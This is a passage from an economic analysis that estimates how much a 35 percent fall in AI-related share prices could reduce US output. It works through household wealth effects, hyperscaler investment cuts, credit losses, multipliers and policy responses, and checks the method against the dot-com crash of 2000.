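A lower growth rate also doesn't show whether the economy will later recover the lost output. If growth returns to normal after one bad year, output stays below its old path permanently. To catch up, the economy has to grow unusually fast for a while.

Global growth figures also depend on how forecasters weight countries. In April 2026 the IMF (2026) expected world growth of 3.2 percent in 2027 by its usual measure, which gives more weight to countries where prices are low, but only 2.6 percent at market exchange rates. A drop to 1 percent would be a loss of 2.2 percentage points on the first measure and 1.6 on the second.

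The forecasts of normal growth differ as well. The IMF's October 2026 forecast already assumes that the boom in AI demand will moderate, as Kurtenbach notes, while Goldman expects business investment to keep growing strongly. The same crash would look less damaging measured against the IMF's forecast.

Most of the remaining gap arises because the estimates include different effects. In Bloomberg's scenario, US growth falls by roughly 2 percentage points after only a 20 percent drop in shares. If households cut spending by 2.7 cents for each dollar of stock wealth they lose, their spending would take two years to fall by about $400 billion, or 1.2 percent of GDP. Much of the fall in growth in Bloomberg's scenario must therefore come from the investment pause, expensive credit and uncertainty.

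Uncertainty is hard to measure, but it could matter a lot. Menzie Chinn, writing on Econbrowser in November, described a sort of consensus that the wealth effect alone would not make US GDP shrink. He added that a disorderly fall in markets would create uncertainty, which itself reduces demand.

### The Economist's ranking of ten bubbles

Another way to judge the danger is to compare AI with many past booms. In 2025 The Economist assessed ten historical bubbles on what started them, how much companies invested, how long the assets lasted and who bore the losses. By its own "rough-and-ready reckoning", a potential AI bubble ranked behind only the three great railway busts of the 19th century, and so ahead of the dot-com boom.

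The ranking is based on an interpretation of history. Booms that politicians start, for example with tax breaks or cheap credit, tend to do more damage than those that a new technology starts, because political incentives encourage investors to act as a herd. British railway investment rose from 5 to 13 percent of GDP between 1844 and 1847, then fell by half, and unemployment doubled. The US electronics boom of the 1960s involved much less investment, and its end barely affected the economy.

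On these criteria AI was a mixed case. Technology had started the boom, but governments were increasingly promoting it. American AI firms had invested 3 to 4 percent of GDP over four years, compared with 15 to 20 percent for British railways in the 1840s. Their assets would last about nine years on average, compared with 15 for telecom assets in the 1990s. The likely losers were mostly insurers, pension funds and rich families, who could absorb losses better than banks.

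AI would probably look more dangerous by the same criteria in December 2026. The four largest hyperscalers alone are spending 2.3 percent of GDP in a single year, and large US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to AI and related companies.

Still, the ranking depends on judgments that others could reasonably make differently. The Economist says technology started the dot-com boom, but a 1996 law that opened US telecom markets to competition also encouraged companies to build networks. Ten bubbles are too few to show how much weight each criterion deserves, and a rank does not translate into a percentage of GDP.

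The same article cites an Oxford Economics estimate that consumers change their spending by 14 cents for every dollar of financial wealth. That figure is almost certainly too high for shares, because it implies that the dot-com crash should have cut US consumption by about 13 percent, but consumption kept growing.

### A worked total for a 35 percent fall

The table adds up the effects of the reference scenario on US output about two years later, using the results for consumption, AI investment and credit.

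| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut in household spending | $259 billion | $699 billion | $829 billion |
| Part that falls on imports | −$26 billion | −$70 billion | −$83 billion |
| AI investment, after imports | $46 billion | $112 billion | $203 billion |
| Spending lost because lenders cut back | $4 billion | $22 billion | $71 billion |
| **Total per year** | **$283 billion** | **$763 billion** | **$1,020 billion** |
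| Share of GDP | 0.9% | 2.3% | 3.1% |
| Multiplier | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| **Loss of output, no policy response** | **1.0%** | **3.3%** | **5.0%** |
| Loss with a limited response | 0.8% | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| Loss with a strong response | 0.4% | 1.3% | 2.0% |

**Household spending.** Households cut yearly spending by 1, 2.7 or 3.2 cents for each dollar of stock wealth they lose, depending on the estimate. These three figures span the credible range. About a tenth of what Americans spend goes to foreign producers, and cuts to that part do not reduce US output.

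**AI investment.** In all three columns, the four largest hyperscalers cut capital spending by a third. The columns differ in how much of the cut falls on imports. Chinn thinks the end of the AI investment boom could have little net effect on US GDP if lost investment and lost imports have similar knock-on effects. The low column comes close to that view.

**Lending.** Credit losses of $28 billion, $144 billion and $473 billion would reduce output only indirectly, if they led lenders to turn away other borrowers. This estimate assumes that banks bear a third of the losses. With a 10 percent capital requirement, each dollar they lose could force them to cut $9 of other lending. Most banks would rebuild their capital from profits, so the estimate assumes that only a fifth of this cut happens. It also assumes that half of the missing loans would have paid for new spending. Each dollar of credit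 losses then reduces spending by 30 cents. These fractions are guesses, but large errors in them would change the total only slightly.

**Overlaps.** The table counts only half of the lending effect, or 15 cents per dollar of credit losses, to avoid counting the same lost spending twice. A family that has already given up on a new car because its shares fell doesn't cut its spending again when the bank refuses it a car loan. The table also leaves out the fall in AI companies' profits, which share prices already reflect, and job losses, which are another measure of the same damage.

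When a restaurant loses customers, its staff and owners have less to spend elsewhere. If people cut their spending on American goods and services by s dollars for each dollar of income they lose, the total loss is the original loss times 1 / (1 − s), which is called the multiplier. If s is 0.29, the multiplier is about 1.4.

In many economic models, cutting interest rates by one percentage point raises output by roughly half a percent after a year or two. In the middle case, a limited policy response would be a one-point cut plus the automatic help from taxes and benefits, which together might offset a quarter of the loss. A strong response would be a three-point cut plus extra government help, which might offset 60 percent. The table applies the same percentages to the low and high cases.

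With inflation at 3.8 percent, the response would probably be between limited and strong. That gives a central estimate of a loss of about 2 percent of GDP, with a plausible range of roughly 0.5 to 4 percent. By Okun's rule, a 2 percent loss would raise unemployment by about 1 percentage point, or 1.7 million people.

GDP would be 2 percent lower than it would otherwise have been, which does not mean it would fall by 2 percent. At the 2.3 percent annual growth the IMF expects, the US economy would expand by about 4.7 percent over two years. Subtracting 2 percent leaves growth of about 1.3 percent a year. The United States could still have a recession if most of the loss came within a few quarters.

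For the same reason, the right comparison with the dot-com crash is its shortfall from trend, not the 0.3 percent fall in output.

### Which inputs matter most

The next table starts from the middle case without a policy response, a loss of 3.3 percent, and changes one number at a time.

| Input | Values tried | Loss of output |
|---|---|---|
| Spending cut per dollar of lost stock wealth | 1 to 3.2 cents | 1.6–3.8% |
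| Policy response | strong to none | 1.3–3.3% |
| Fall in share prices | 25 to 50% | 2.5–4.4% |
| Multiplier | 1.2 to 1.6 | 2.8–3.8% |
| Share of AI investment cut that falls on imports | 81 to 18% | 3.0–3.7% |
| Credit losses | $28 billion to $473 billion | 3.2–3.5% |

By this calculation, the debt and circular deals that many commentators emphasize matter much less than how shareholders react, so better estimates of household behavior would improve the forecast more than better estimates of AI debt. That conclusion holds only while banks and other lenders keep functioning. A panic in which sound companies could not borrow would do far more than 15 cents of damage for each dollar of credit losses.

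The total also leaves out most business investment. Companies other than the hyperscalers invest nearly $4 trillion a year. If they cut this by 5 percent and a third of the cut fell on imports, output would drop by another 0.4 percent before the multiplier. In 2001 and 2002 the fall in investment spread well beyond telecoms, so this omission makes the central estimate more likely to be too low than too high.

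### Testing the method on the dot-com crash

We can try the same method on the crash of 2000. Households owned about $13 trillion of shares and the S&P 500 fell 49 percent, so at 2.7 cents per dollar lost, they should have cut spending by about $172 billion a year, or $155 billion after imports. Business investment fell by 1.3 percent of GDP, or about $133 billion, which leaves $89 billion after taking off a third for imports. Junk-bond losses of $142 billion add about $21 billion.

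The total is $265 billion, or 2.6 percent of GDP at the time. With a multiplier of 1.4, the loss without any policy response would have been 3.6 percent. A strong response would have reduced it to about 1.4 percent.

By mid-2003 output was between 1.3 and 4.8 percent below its normal path, depending on whether normal growth was 2 or 3.5 percent a year. The method's estimate is near the low end of that range, most likely because other events also hurt the economy in those years, including the September 11 attacks and the accounting scandals. Policy may also have helped less than the calculation assumes.

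This is a weak test, because almost any reasonable method would give an answer within such a wide range and the investment figure comes from hindsight. A forecaster in March 2000 would have had to predict the investment slump, which professional forecasters failed to do even a year later.

### The limits of arguing from one crash

The dot-com crash is a single case. The S&P 500 lost about a third of its value in 1987 without causing a recession, while the crash of 2008 came with a much deeper recession than that of 2001. Banks, inflation and house prices explain much of why these episodes ended so differently. The dot-com crash is a reasonable comparison for AI because both involve technology companies, but we can infer little about those other conditions from that similarity.

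A share-price fall and a recession can also have a common cause. Suppose an oil shock directly cuts output by 1.5 percent and pushes shares down 20 percent, and the fall in shares then cuts output by another 1 percent. Someone who saw only the fall in shares and the total output loss of 2.5 percent might blame shares for all of it. They would then forecast a 2.5 percent loss from a 20 percent fall without an oil shock, when the actual loss would be 1 percent.

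The county comparison largely avoids this problem for household spending, but nobody has an equally good method for investment. If customers are paying less for AI than expected, hyperscalers will build less even if their shares don't fall.

The damage may also grow faster than the fall in shares. Suppose the Federal Reserve and Congress can together offset a loss of up to 2 percent of output. They could then fully offset a shock of 2 percent, but a shock of 4 percent would still reduce output by 2 percent. Going from a 25 percent fall in shares to a 50 percent fall, as in the reference cases, could therefore much more than double the damage. Similarly, a bank with spare capital can absorb a small loss but has to cut lending after a large one.

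Some forces work in the other direction too. Households may react to the first few trillion dollars of losses and then decide that prices have fallen far enough to recover. But the bad outcomes are likely to come together, because a larger fall in shares is more likely to cause defaults and frighten lenders. Changing one input at a time hides this connection between them.

### The case for a milder outcome than 2001

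A milder outcome is most plausible if customers keep paying for AI while investors value the companies less. Capital Economics argues that the United States would then probably avoid a recession, according to EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026). Data centers take a long time to build, so contractors would keep working on projects they had already started. Technology companies have hired little, so they have fewer new employees to lay off. Neil Shearing, the firm's chief economist, expects suppliers such as Taiwan and South Korea to suffer more of the damage.

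The fall in shares might also be much smaller than 35 percent. If the S&P 500 ended 17 percent below its peak, as Capital Economics forecasts, and households cut spending by 2.7 cents for each dollar they lost, they would spend about $340 billion less. Excluding the part that would have gone to imports, that is 0.9 percent of GDP, spread over two years. Low household debt would make it easier for families to keep spending, and the largest AI companies have profits that most internet companies never had.

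AI could raise output at the same time. According to Xinhua, the OECD estimates that AI could add 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points a year to productivity growth if companies use it more widely and intensively. Two years at the top of that range would make up for more than half of a 2 percent loss of output. But fewer than 10 percent of people use AI intensively at work every day, so the gain may come too late. Higher productivity would not protect jobs either, as the jobless recovery after 2001 showed.

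### The case for a worse outcome than 2001

The damage could be worse this time because household stock wealth is much larger relative to spending than it was in early 2000. Policymakers also have less room to respond. Pringle reports that Michael Pearce, chief US economist at Oxford Economics, expects the next downturn to be "deeper and more painful" partly because of this limited room.

Households and governments would also have less to fall back on in another shock. The OECD found that many households had been drawing on their savings to keep spending during the energy shock of 2026, while governments had added to already stretched public debts.

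Pearce is especially worried about jobs. He points out that after the dot-com crash, unemployment did not return to its 2000 low until 2018. He thinks that companies have barely begun to reorganize their workforces around AI, and that they tend to do so in downturns. He also sees weaker hiring by small businesses, although the smallest firms added 28,000 jobs in October, slightly more than the largest, according to the payroll company ADP.

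If share prices fell by 35 percent and stayed there for a year, the case for a worse outcome would be more convincing than the case for a milder one, because it relies mainly on conditions that are already visible, such as the size of household stock wealth, high inflation and public debt. The milder case depends on either a smaller fall or households that barely react to their losses. However, Pearce's warning is about how deep the next recession will be, and he expects 2027 to be another strong year.
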